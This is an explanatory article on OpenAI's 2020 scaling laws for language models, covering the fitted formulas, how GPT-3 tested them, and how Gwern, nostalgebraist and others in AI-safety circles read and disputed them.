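# How OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws for language models were read and used

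## What did OpenAI's January 2020 paper measure and claim?

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of data it learned from and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers obtain these formulas by fitting curves to the results of many training runs. In January 2020, OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, published the best-known set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The paper reported that the prediction error of language models falls along smooth, simple curves as each of these three quantities grows. Developers later used it to help decide how large to build their next models, forecasters to estimate when much more capable systems might arrive, and safety researchers to support arguments about what those systems would look like.

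### The basic terms

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into parts, so "highest" may become "high" and "est" (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). OpenAI's vocabulary in 2020 had 50,257 tokens, and ordinary web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word.

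The model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network processes text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Training applies an old statistical principle to billions of tokens. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces the principle with a coin that lands heads 17 times out of 20. The natural estimate for its chance of heads is 0.85, because that value makes the observed result most probable.

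The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, or loss for short. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model's loss is the average of this over many tokens, measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The test loss, which is the loss on text that the model did not see in training, is the one that matters in practice.

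Compute means the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The usual unit is the petaflop-day, which is the 8.64 × 10^19 operations that a machine running at 10^15 operations per second performs in a day.

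A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If y = x^-0.5, then quadrupling x halves y, whether x starts at 1 or at a billion. A power law is a straight line when plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the exponent is the line's slope. People are tempted to extrapolate from power laws because they can easily extend a straight line beyond the data.

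### The experiment

Kaplan and colleagues trained many Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. At each position, a Transformer can draw on information from all the earlier tokens in its window, which was usually 1,024 tokens long in these experiments. The networks ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. These counts exclude the embedding tables, the lists of numbers that represent each vocabulary entry and each position in the window. They found that the trend with model size was much cleaner without them.

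The models were trained on WebText2, the text of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. The score was a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. WebText2 came to 96 gigabytes, or about 23 billion tokens, and OpenAI set aside 660 million of those tokens for testing.

A standard run took 250,000 steps, each of which adjusted the parameters once after processing a batch of 524,288 tokens. This came to 131 billion tokens, or between five and six passes through the collection. To isolate the effect of data, the researchers trained a network of roughly 700 million parameters on subsets of the text, the smallest about 22 million tokens, and stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling. They also varied the depth and width of the networks, the batch size and the length of the window.

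In 2017, Hestness and colleagues had studied how error scales with data and model size, and in 2019 Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted a formula much like OpenAI's. The January 2020 paper covered a far wider range of sizes for one kind of model and added compute as a separate quantity.

### Three laws and when each applies

The paper gives a separate law for each quantity, and each law holds only when that quantity is the bottleneck. Size is the bottleneck for a small network trained on unlimited text. When a large network has little text to train on, the bottleneck is data, and adding parameters will not help much.

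| Bottleneck | Law for the test loss L | Conditions | Effect of doubling | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | Ample text, training continued until the loss nearly stops falling | 5% lower | about 9,000 times |
| Data (D, in tokens) | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | Large network, training stopped when test loss stops falling | 6% lower | about 1,500 times |
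| Compute (C, in petaflop-days) | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | Ample text, best model size for the budget, small batches | 3% lower | about a million times |

The last two columns follow from the exponents alone. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^-0.076, or 0.95. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^-0.050, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss through compute takes 2^20, or 1,048,576, times as much compute, because 2^20 raised to the power of 0.050 equals 2.

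The large constants set the height of each line. They would change with a different vocabulary or a different way of splitting text into tokens, so the researchers attach no fundamental meaning to them. They do let us calculate specific losses. For the largest network, with 1.5 billion parameters, the first law gives 2.30 nats, the loss of a model that assigns the correct token a probability of one tenth every time. The compute law gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop-day, 2.37 for ten and 2.11 for a hundred.

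Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses that with exponents this small, huge increases in compute can produce only modest reductions in loss. But the loss is a logarithm averaged per token, so small changes add up over a passage. At a loss of 2.30 nats, a 5% reduction is about 0.12 nats. This reduction raises the probability the model gives the right token by about 12% on (geometric) average, and the probability of a whole 1,000-token passage (some 700 words) by a factor of about 10^51. Neither figure shows how much more useful the better model would be.

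The paper contains two versions of the compute law. The raw measurements, made with a fixed batch of 524,288 tokens, give an exponent of 0.057. Early in training, though, batches of that size waste computation, since a smaller batch would have moved the parameters in nearly the same direction. The authors therefore estimated how much compute each run would have needed with much smaller batches, and fitted the law again to the adjusted figures. The new fit gave an exponent of 0.050, and they recommend this version for predictions, although it is further removed from the raw data than the other two laws.

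When size and data both constrain the model, a joint formula takes over:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

α_N and α_D are the two exponents and N_c and D_c the two constants, all refitted for this formula. The second term vanishes with unlimited data, leaving the law for parameters, and the first vanishes with an unlimited network, leaving the law for data. The joint formula describes overfitting, the point at which a network has begun to learn chance features of its training text and extra size stops helping. The amount of overfitting depends on the ratio N^0.74/D, so a network eight times as large needs roughly five times as much text to avoid it. By this estimate, WebText2 was big enough for networks of up to about a billion parameters, and the largest networks in the experiment were already slightly short of text.

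### How to divide a compute budget

Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large network on little text or a small network on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues used two methods to work out the best split between network size and training text.

The first method was to find which network had reached the lowest loss at each level of compute. The second used a formula for the learning curves. After the first stretch of training, the loss of a network with N parameters after S steps was close to the sum of two terms, (N_c/N)^0.077 and (S_c/S)^0.76. A larger network makes the first term smaller, but with compute fixed it can train for fewer steps, which makes the second term larger. Calculus gives the size that minimizes the sum.

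The two methods roughly agreed. In the measurements, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. The formula gave C^0.71 for model size. By the measured exponents, ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. With a billion times the compute, the model grows by a factor of 3.7 million and the text by a factor of about 270. Most of the additional text would go into larger batches, which many processors can work through at the same time, so the number of consecutive steps would less than double. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) revised this rule in favour of more text.

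The fitted formulas implied that training is most efficient when it stops early, at a loss about 10% above the one the network would eventually reach. Researchers at the time usually trained a network until its loss had almost levelled off. Compared with training a network to within 2% of its final loss, stopping at the efficient point reaches the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters, about an eighth as many steps and 65% less compute.

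### The other claims, and the caveats

Besides the three laws and the allocation rule, the paper made several claims that its readers took up:

- Scale matters far more than shape. With the number of parameters held fixed, it makes little difference, within wide limits, whether a network is deep and narrow or shallow and wide.
- Larger networks are more sample-efficient, meaning that they reach a given loss after seeing less text.
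- Learning curves are predictable. From the early part of a run one can estimate roughly where the loss would be after much longer training.
- Progress carries over to other kinds of text. On books, Wikipedia and general web pages the networks did somewhat worse than on WebText2, but the gap stayed nearly constant, and their loss there fell in step with the loss on WebText2.
- The trends showed no sign of bending at the upper end of the range. They had to flatten somewhere, because no model can predict language perfectly, and the authors made a rough guess at where.

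"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that models would keep performing better as they got larger, and suggested that "big models may be more important than big data."

In an appendix on caveats, Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws, and they called the scaling with model size and compute "especially mysterious". Without a theory, they noted, it is hard to tell in what circumstances the laws can be trusted. A straight line across eight orders of magnitude of compute is good evidence for the trend within that range, but it does not show whether the trend continues for another three. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to individual molecules. Physicists eventually developed a theory of molecules that explained the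 gas law and where it fails, and Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a similar theory behind their scaling laws.

The gap has not closed since. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) approaches the problem by splitting the loss into the contributions of each additional token of context. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) obtains exact laws for a next-token predictor that is useful for testing theory but drastically simpler than a full Transformer. Zhao advises reading "law" here as a regularity within one family of experiments. It can hold well as long as the architecture, text, training method and measurement method stay comparable, but the fit alone does not reveal the mechanism behind it.

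The remaining caveats are more technical, but some of them bear directly on the numbers above:

- The fits were poor for the smallest datasets, where a single pass through the text took only 40 steps.
- The authors did not experiment with regularization (techniques that discourage a network from memorizing), and better techniques might have changed the results for small datasets.
- Their estimate of compute left out the part of the cost that grows with the length of the window, which could distort the picture for very long windows.
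- They had little confidence in their batch-size formula far outside the range they had tested.
- They might have missed some training setting that affects scaling. In particular, they had not tried higher learning rates (larger adjustments per step) for short runs, although they suspected that short runs could use them. The allocation rule recommends just such short runs.

The paper also left open whether a lower loss makes a model better at anything people care about. Everything it measured was next-token prediction.

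### GPT-3 as the first large test

Four months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest network in the January experiment. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or 3,640 petaflop-days. By the same calculation, a standard January run with 1.5 billion parameters took about 14 petaflop-days.

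The scaling laws contributed to the decision to build GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper's contribution notes credit Kaplan and McCandlish with initially predicting that a giant language model would show continued gains, and with using the laws to guide the choice of model size and data. OpenAI therefore committed a great deal of money to a prediction that could have turned out to be wrong.

GPT-3 was the largest of eight models, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters. To plot loss against compute, Brown and colleagues added six much smaller models, down to 100,000 parameters. The law describes the lowest loss that any of the models reached at each level of compute. Brown and colleagues found that the January trend continued for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's follow-up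 paper from October, lists the fit for these models as (C / (3.47 × 10^8))^-0.048, or 2.57 × C^-0.048. At 3,640 petaflop-days, this gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. A model with that loss gives the correct next token a probability of about 18%, as a geometric average.

The exponent, on which the forecast depended, hardly moved, from 0.050 to 0.048. The height of the line matches too, with the January formula giving 1.76 nats at GPT-3's compute. This second match is weaker evidence, because GPT-3 was trained on a different mixture of text, mostly filtered web pages with some books and Wikipedia, and the January formula uses the adjusted compute figures. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, used 268 petaflop-days, so the evidence for the last factor of 14 in compute comes from a single training run. Still, extending the January line to a model trained with some 270 times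 the compute would have predicted its loss very closely.

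## How did the results reach a wider audience?

Some people who later used the scaling laws saw them before publication. In the January 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues thank eleven people for discussions and for comments on drafts. One is Paul Christiano, who then led OpenAI's research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Another is Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, who later in 2020 circulated a long forecast of when AI might transform the economy. The paper therefore had readers in AI safety four months before GPT-3 appeared, though the acknowledgements do not show what Christiano or Cotra thought of the results.

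### The first newsletter review

The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, reviewed the paper in early 2020. The reviewer, who signs as Nicholas, was very optimistic about language modelling because the consistent power law implied that more data, compute and parameters would keep improving the models. But he was wary of drawing conclusions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He wanted the finding tested on vision, audio and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, before extending it even to other narrow fields.

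In the same issue, the newsletter's editor, Rohin Shah, summarized a 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which had found smooth power laws for both image classification and language but had not varied compute. A third item covered DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for splitting one model across many machines, which made it possible to train models with more than 100 billion parameters. Its reviewer thought developers might not use the technique heavily until typical models grew. Microsoft's largest model had 17 billion parameters at the time, and GPT-3, which followed in May, was ten times that size.

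### The quarrel over GPT-3

Within days of the GPT-3 paper's release, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) attacked it in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI. He was not sceptical of language models. He had fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on at least eleven collections of text, and his Tumblr bot, which was built on GPT-2, had published more than 5,000 posts.

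He argued that GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what a much larger Transformer could do, which hardly anyone knew at the time. By May 2020 this was common knowledge, and several groups had already built models larger than GPT-2. In his view, GPT-3 repeated the demonstration with a still larger model.

His other complaints concerned few-shot learning, which OpenAI had put in the paper's title. In few-shot learning, a user includes a few worked examples in the prompt, such as three countries with their capitals, and the model completes the next one without any change to its parameters. OpenAI tested GPT-3 this way on standard benchmarks, and nostalgebraist found the results weak. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, one example helped, but further examples added little. GPT-3 also scored lower than much smaller models that had received further training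 on each test.

The arithmetic results puzzled him more. OpenAI gave GPT-3 fifty solved problems before each question. He reasoned that a model that had already learned to add from its training text should not need fifty examples to recognize addition. If it was instead working out the rules from the examples, it had a general ability to pick up formal systems, which would be astonishing, and he doubted that the researchers believed it. In the comments he proposed testing the model on made-up arithmetics, in which the symbols follow other rules, to see whether it handled them about as well as the real one. He was more impressed by an experiment that the paper barely discussed, in which GPT-3 used a newly invented word correctly in a sentence six times out of six.

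The most popular reply at the time came from Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts about AI. He pointed out that OpenAI had predicted in its GPT-2 paper that the same design would gain more general abilities as it grew, and that GPT-3 had now confirmed the prediction. He and nostalgebraist hardly disagreed about the facts. When another commenter, dxu, asked nostalgebraist what he would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters, he said he would have expected about what OpenAI found: a lower loss, better scores and a continuing lead for models with further training. He therefore found the paper dull, but it was news to readers who had half expected the trend to break.

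They did disagree about the individual tasks. On many of them, nostalgebraist saw curves that had flattened below the level of specially trained models, or that were too noisy to read. dxu listed eight tasks, including arithmetic and unscrambling words, on which small models made little progress and larger ones then improved sharply. If abilities can appear that suddenly, a flat curve at 175 billion parameters does not show that a task is out of reach. Several of these jumps looked like noise to nostalgebraist. The data could not settle the matter, because for at least three of the eight tasks the jump consisted of a single point, the score of the largest model. A commenter weakened one of nostalgebraist's examples of a flat curve, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, by reporting that somebody had closed half the gap just by writing better prompts.

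None of this touched the January laws. nostalgebraist described the fall in loss as "remarkably smooth and predictable" and accepted that it continued up to GPT-3. What he denied was that few-shot scores behaved the same way. Readers who accepted the same loss curve drew very different conclusions from it:

- One commenter's confidence that language models could keep scaling rose from 60% to 90%, and the probability of being within five years of some kind of transformative AI from about 20% to 30%.
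- Another went from under 30% to over 60% on whether scaling up current techniques would lead to superintelligence.
- nostalgebraist himself saw no clear trend toward human level in few-shot learning, and expected any role for Transformers in AGI to need better ways of drawing on what they know.

In a later review of his own post, he stood by most of the criticism. He withdrew the claim that this was about the least interesting Transformer paper imaginable in 2020, because it was important to learn what happens when a model is made so much larger, even if the answer was nothing especially new. He also admitted that he had misread OpenAI, which his critics had understood better. He had thought few-shot prompting was a demonstration that nobody would use in practice, and he was "blindsided" when the company released GPT-3 as a commercial service that customers instruct in plain language.

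### Gwern's essay

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who publishes long essays on his website, was among those critics. In the comments he compared nostalgebraist to a hostile journal referee. He first published his own account of GPT-3 in his monthly newsletter, in *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020), and told subscribers in *July 2020 News* (2020) that he had considerably expanded it. That account became *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), probably the best-known informal reading of the January paper. Gwern kept revising the essay and was still adding notes in October 2025, so the current text differs slightly from the one people read in 2020.

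The scaling hypothesis is the view that intelligence needs little more than simple networks and learning rules, applied to varied experience at enormous scale. In the strong version, researchers need only find one design that scales, such as the Transformer, and train ever larger copies of it. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it helps with the training task. Gwern contrasts this with a weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. In the weak version, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms one at a time, somewhat like rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. Each module can then grow very large, but enlarging the existing modules won't make up for missing ones.

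To explain why scale should produce new abilities, Gwern suggests thinking of a large network as a huge collection of smaller candidate solutions. For addition, for example, the simplest solution at first is to memorize sums, since a table of tens of thousands of them may take up less of the network than a general method would. But text from the whole internet contains far more sums than any table could hold. The table has to keep growing as training continues, and eventually a general method becomes the simpler way to predict the next token. Small networks, and networks trained on narrow collections of text, never reach that point. Gwern offers this as a guess assembled from several lines of research, and his examples from games, robotics and image recognition are not controlled comparisons. He also argues separately that a model could reach a human level of loss only by understanding what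 it reads.

When he first took an interest in AI, in 2004, he thought talk of this kind was numerology. Even in early 2020, the results of several other large models made him suspect that the curves had started to bend and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 changed his mind. He estimated that it cost about $5 million to train and that models with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million, which a large company could easily afford.

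Gwern thought only OpenAI had done this because it could not match DeepMind's staff or Google's money, so it bet, as a start-up might, on one important idea that its rivals rejected. It set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for the computing power. By his account, OpenAI would lose little if the idea was wrong, because it could never have beaten DeepMind by DeepMind's own methods, while DeepMind had secure funding and could go slowly. He thought such rivals were too set in their views to change course before it was too late, and he complained that most machine-learning researchers disdained the hypothesis. He noted that, as of 26 October 2020, nobody else had published a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) with more than 17 billion parameters.

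The part of this story about OpenAI has some support, since the scaling laws did contribute to the decision to build GPT-3. Gwern inferred the rest as an outsider, and it was soon out of date. By May 2022 he was writing that DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, were "prioritizing scaling".

### What the essay took from the January paper

Many readers probably first encountered the scaling laws in Gwern's essay. It reproduces the January paper's three straight-line plots of loss against compute, data and parameters, then a projection from the same paper that extends the lines far beyond the data, and finally the corresponding plot for GPT-3. Gwern captioned the projection "still room beyond GPT-3."

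Kaplan and colleagues had drawn that projection for a different reason, to show that two of their own laws conflict at around 10,000 petaflop-days. They expected the trends to fail there or sooner, though they warned that the true figure might be ten times higher or lower. GPT-3, at 3,640 petaflop-days, was already within that range. Gwern estimated the loss of a possible successor with up to a thousand times GPT-3's compute, or 3.6 million petaflop-days, which is 36 times the upper end of the range. He made the estimate conditional on the curve continuing that far, but the paper gave him little reason to expect that it would.

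Gwern is more careful about abilities in the essay. The formulas had predicted GPT-3's loss but none of its skills. On whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, the size at which those skills would appear, he writes, "Not that I know of." He also did not know what a larger model would learn, and could find nobody who did.

### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, and asks what another large cut would bring. The two loss figures are in different units.

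For GPT-2 he started from a perplexity of about 10, which he read off a chart in the GPT-2 paper. Perplexity is another way of stating the loss: a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as somebody choosing among ten equally likely tokens. To turn perplexity into a loss one takes the logarithm. Gwern used base 2, which gives 3.32 bits. For GPT-3 he used the formula fitted to its training runs, 2.57 × C^-0.048, which gives nats. In a common unit the comparison looks like this:

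| | Nats per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 |
| Fall | 25% | 25% |

Under the scaling laws, GPT-3 could not have halved GPT-2's loss. With an exponent of 0.048, halving the loss would take about 1.9 million times as much compute. GPT-3 used roughly 260 times as much as a standard January run with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2. A model with half of GPT-2's loss would give the correct token a probability of about 32%, on geometric average, whereas GPT-3 gave it about 18%.

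Even the 25% is approximate, because the two models were tested on different data. GPT-2's figure comes from WebText, the forerunner of WebText2, and GPT-3's from its own broader mixture. Using GPT-3's formula for both avoids this problem. It gives 2.26 nats for the 14 petaflop-days of that January run, which makes the fall 23%.

Correcting the mistake helps Gwern's argument. He reasoned that if a cut of 50% had brought so many new abilities, a further cut of about 30%, to 1.24 nats, might bring many more. In fact the first cut was 0.57 nats and the second would be 0.49 if the curve held, so the second would be almost as large as the first.

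Neither the 1.24 nor a bolder calculation in a footnote depends on the faulty figure. In the footnote, Gwern supposes that GPT-3's loss is twice a human's, which puts human loss at about 0.86 nats, and calculates that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to match it. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, that would happen around 2027. If developers instead waited while costs halved every 16 months, the price would drop from $10 trillion to about $1 billion by 2038.

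The factor of two is the weak point because Gwern found hardly any measurements of how well people predict text. He relied largely on one test, which asks readers to guess the last word of a passage, and on a human score that OpenAI had mentioned without a source. Because the exponent is so small, a slightly different target changes the answer greatly. If people score 1.0 nat instead of 0.86, the model needs about 95,000 times GPT-3's compute, less than a twentieth of Gwern's figure. Gwern himself called the extrapolation irresponsible.

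### Blogs, news sites and a forum

On 2 June 2020, links to two pieces on GPT-3 appeared on LessWrong. One was Gwern's newsletter, which received 32 points and 7 comments. The other was "GPT-3: A Summary", a blog post by the programmer Leo Gao, which received 20 points and no comments. Points on LessWrong are weighted votes and a poor measure of readership, but these scores were modest. That summer Gao helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build open models like GPT-3. By the autumn, Gwern counted it among the few organizations that took scaling seriously.

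A larger and more general audience heard of the argument through Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, covered subjects from medicine to politics. On 10 June he published "The Obligatory GPT-3 Post", which he introduced as a summary of questions that other people had raised, above all the enthusiast Gwern and the critic nostalgebraist. He said he broadly trusted both of them on AI. Two days later the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released a 26-minute recording of the post, *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020).

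In late July the technology news site Slashdot picked up a LessWrong post about an "AI overhang", the idea that people might have been able to build transformative AI for some time without realizing it. In the comments under Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang* (2020), one reader objected that there was no evidence that such AI was even possible, and a joke in reply earned the site's top score. Gwern joined the thread to complain that the well-informed commenters had left Slashdot long ago.

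By autumn there was too much material for one person to follow. On 30 October 2020, in the same week as OpenAI's paper on images, video and mathematics, Gwern announced a Reddit forum called r/mlscaling. Most research used small models, he wrote in *ML Scaling Subreddit*, and he wanted a place for work that, like high-energy physics, needed special methods and large investments. The topics included who would pay for such work and its global consequences. According to statistics that Gwern (2021) saved from his Twitter account, the announcement had been displayed about 28,000 times by the following February and had drawn 466 interactions. A joke about horse racing from the same month had been displayed slightly more often but had drawn only 95 interactions.

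Reddit's */r/mlscaling* forum grew slowly and had 11,583 subscribers in late November 2024. Its founder called the forum an excellent resource in *My ML Scaling bibliography* (Gwern, 2021), but he had started a separate list of papers for anyone who wanted something better organized than a stream of posts or his own essay.

Interest on LessWrong rose much more steeply. LessWrong's *Scaling laws* page lists the post that announced the forum with 21 points and no comments. A July 2022 post by nostalgebraist about the revised allocation rule received 425 points and 129 comments. The site had more readers by then, so not all of the difference reflects interest in scaling. Nostalgebraist had not switched between supporting and doubting scaling in the meantime. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (nostalgebraist, 2021), he complained that nearly everyone else seemed either too impressed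 by the idea of scaling or not impressed enough.

Gwern's essay also had academic readers. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), a theoretical paper, cites it along with both of OpenAI's 2020 papers. This is only one citation, but theorists rarely cite essays from personal websites. There is much less evidence that the essay changed what any company did. The laboratories already had the January paper and GPT-3 itself to guide them, and Gwern wrote as an observer of their decisions.

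### Gwern's predictions two years on

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Gwern wrote that researchers had first scoffed at GPT-3, then claimed within half a year that they had seen it coming, and by 2022 dismissed better results from bigger models as mere engineering. He cited the post "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" as the consensus of May 2020. That overstates the agreement, at least on LessWrong, where the most popular comment under the post disagreed with it. Gwern saw no reason to change his mind about the scaling hypothesis, because the curves had not bent.

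He then made predictions for the next two years, and later added verdicts in brackets, some of them in 2025.

| Prediction in May 2022 | Gwern's later verdict |
|---|---|
| The largest companies will fear bad publicity too much to give users direct access to their best models | The most important wrong prediction |
| Somebody will get around to generating music | Right; he names the services Suno and Udio |
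| Neural networks will start to replace older methods for data in tables | Largely true |
| The largest vision models will resist images altered to fool them, with no special techniques | Not yet proven; researchers dropped the question |
| Models trained continuously will keep learning without special methods | Supported by research, but not in practical use |
| PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, will remain the largest dense Transformer | None |

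Gwern was likely to be lenient in marking his own predictions, and several are too vague to fail clearly. The last is the most closely connected to the scaling laws. He derived it from the 2022 revision of the allocation rule, which shifted the balance towards more text. He still held that scaling would continue, but he expected the growth in parameters, which the January paper had emphasised most, to stop.

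Gwern's clearest errors were about how companies would behave. He did not foresee that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would frighten Google and others into offering their models to the public, and he maintains that nobody could have. He made a similar mistake near the beginning of the original essay, where he called it unlikely that many organizations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race. Later in the essay he asked whether GPT-3 might set off a race towards models a hundred times larger, trained on text, images and video and able to act on their own. In October 2025 he added a note answering "Roughly, yes."

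## Do larger models learn more from the same text?

Kaplan and colleagues predicted that larger language models would "also be much more sample efficient than has been previously appreciated." Caballero and Neal, in *Neural Scaling Laws*, a set of lecture slides, gave the point a slide of its own, right after the basic laws. Readers took it to mean up to three different things:

- A larger network reaches a given loss after reading fewer tokens.
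- Efficient training of larger networks therefore takes little additional text.
- A large enough network learns from about as little data as a person does.

OpenAI's training runs directly support the claim about fewer tokens. The other two need further assumptions, and they have fared worse.

### Fewer tokens to the same loss

The January learning-curve formula gives the loss of a network with N parameters after S steps:

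L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss the network would approach if it trained forever on fresh text. The second is how far the network's loss still is above that limit. S is the minimum number of steps, meaning the adjustments the network would need to reach its current loss if its batches were very large. The second term does not contain N, so after the same number of these steps, a small and a large network are equally far above their own limits, and the large one has a lower loss only because its limit is lower.

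A network with 10^8 parameters has a loss floor of 2.80 nats, and one with 10^9 parameters has a floor of 2.35. To reach a loss of 3.0, the smaller network has to train until the second term falls to 0.20, while the larger one can stop at 0.65. The critical batch size, beyond which larger batches begin to waste computation, is used to convert steps into text. It depends on the loss and not on the size of the network, and at 3.0 nats it is about 1.07 million tokens. Multiplying it by the minimum number of steps gives the least text needed to reach that loss.

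| Target loss (nats) | Minimum steps, 10^8 parameters | Minimum steps, 10^9 parameters | Minimum text, 10^8 | Minimum text, 10^9 | Compute of the larger network relative to the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 17,800 | 3,700 | 19 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 2.1 times |
| 2.90 | 45,100 | 4,600 | 57 billion | 6 billion | about equal |
| 2.85 | 117,000 | 5,200 | 160 billion | 7 billion | 0.4 times |
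| 2.75 | out of reach | 7,000 | out of reach | 11 billion | – |

To reach a loss of 3.0 nats, the larger network needs about a fifth of the text, but each of its steps takes ten times as much compute, so it uses about twice as much compute overall. At 2.9 nats the two networks use about the same amount. Below that, the larger one needs less compute as well as less text, because the smaller one is approaching the lowest loss it can reach.

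The saving therefore depends on the target loss. Kaplan and colleagues reported that sample efficiency improves by a factor of almost 100, but they were comparing a very large network with the smallest one that could reach the same loss. That small network is close to the lowest loss it can reach, so the contrast is about as large as it can be. In a more typical case, they calculated that a network 2.2 times the most compute-efficient size reaches the same loss in 45% fewer steps but uses 20% more compute.

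The formula fits poorly early in training and assumes that the network never sees the same text twice. Within those limits, there is little reason to doubt that larger models learn more from the same text, since the measured learning curves show this without any formula.

### How much text should a larger network get?

The January paper's abstract says that larger models are more sample-efficient, "such that" efficient training uses very large models and a relatively modest amount of data. The words "such that" wrongly suggest that this advice on allocation follows from the finding about sample efficiency.

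Sample efficiency compares two networks at the same loss, but a developer with more compute wants a lower loss and must divide that compute between network size and text. According to the fitted values, training should stop at 3.09 nats for a network with 10^8 parameters, after about 11,000 minimum steps, and at 2.59 nats for one with 10^9, after about 13,900. The critical batch size also more than doubles between those two losses, so a network ten times as large should train on about three times as much text.

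This factor of three depends on the fitted exponents. The exponents for size (0.077) and steps (0.76) account for only about a quarter more steps, and the exponent for the critical batch size (0.21) accounts for the rest. Extra steps soon yield most of their benefit, while extra size keeps lowering the loss slowly, so most new compute should go into size. If the exponents for size and steps were closer together, this advice would change, but larger networks would still be more sample-efficient.

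The formula behind the 2022 revision of the rule shows this. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain it as a sum of three costs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of language itself, the middle term is the loss added by having too small a network, and the last is the loss added by having too little text. For any positive α, increasing N shrinks the middle term, so a larger network can reach the same loss with fewer tokens. But for a given compute budget C = 6ND, the best amount of text grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, that is the square root of compute, and a network ten times as large should get ten times as much text instead of three times as much.

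Developers now use far more text than either rule recommends. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) counts the training tokens of 257 base models, meaning models not yet trained further as assistants. Among dense models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below a billion parameters, 1,040 between one and ten billion, and 210 between ten and a hundred billion. The 2022 revision's ratio was 20, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. One reason to train so far past the efficient point is that small models are cheaper to run, and neither rule includes that cost.

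### Is GPT-3 as frugal as a person?

Daniel Kokotajlo noticed that people in AI safety were repeating two conflicting claims. The first was that deep learning needs far more data than people do. The second, which they drew from the scaling papers, was that bigger networks need less and less data and would soon have to see each item only once. In his LessWrong question *Is GPT-3 already sample-efficient?*, he proposed to find out by counting how often a fact has to appear in the training text before GPT-3 learns it.

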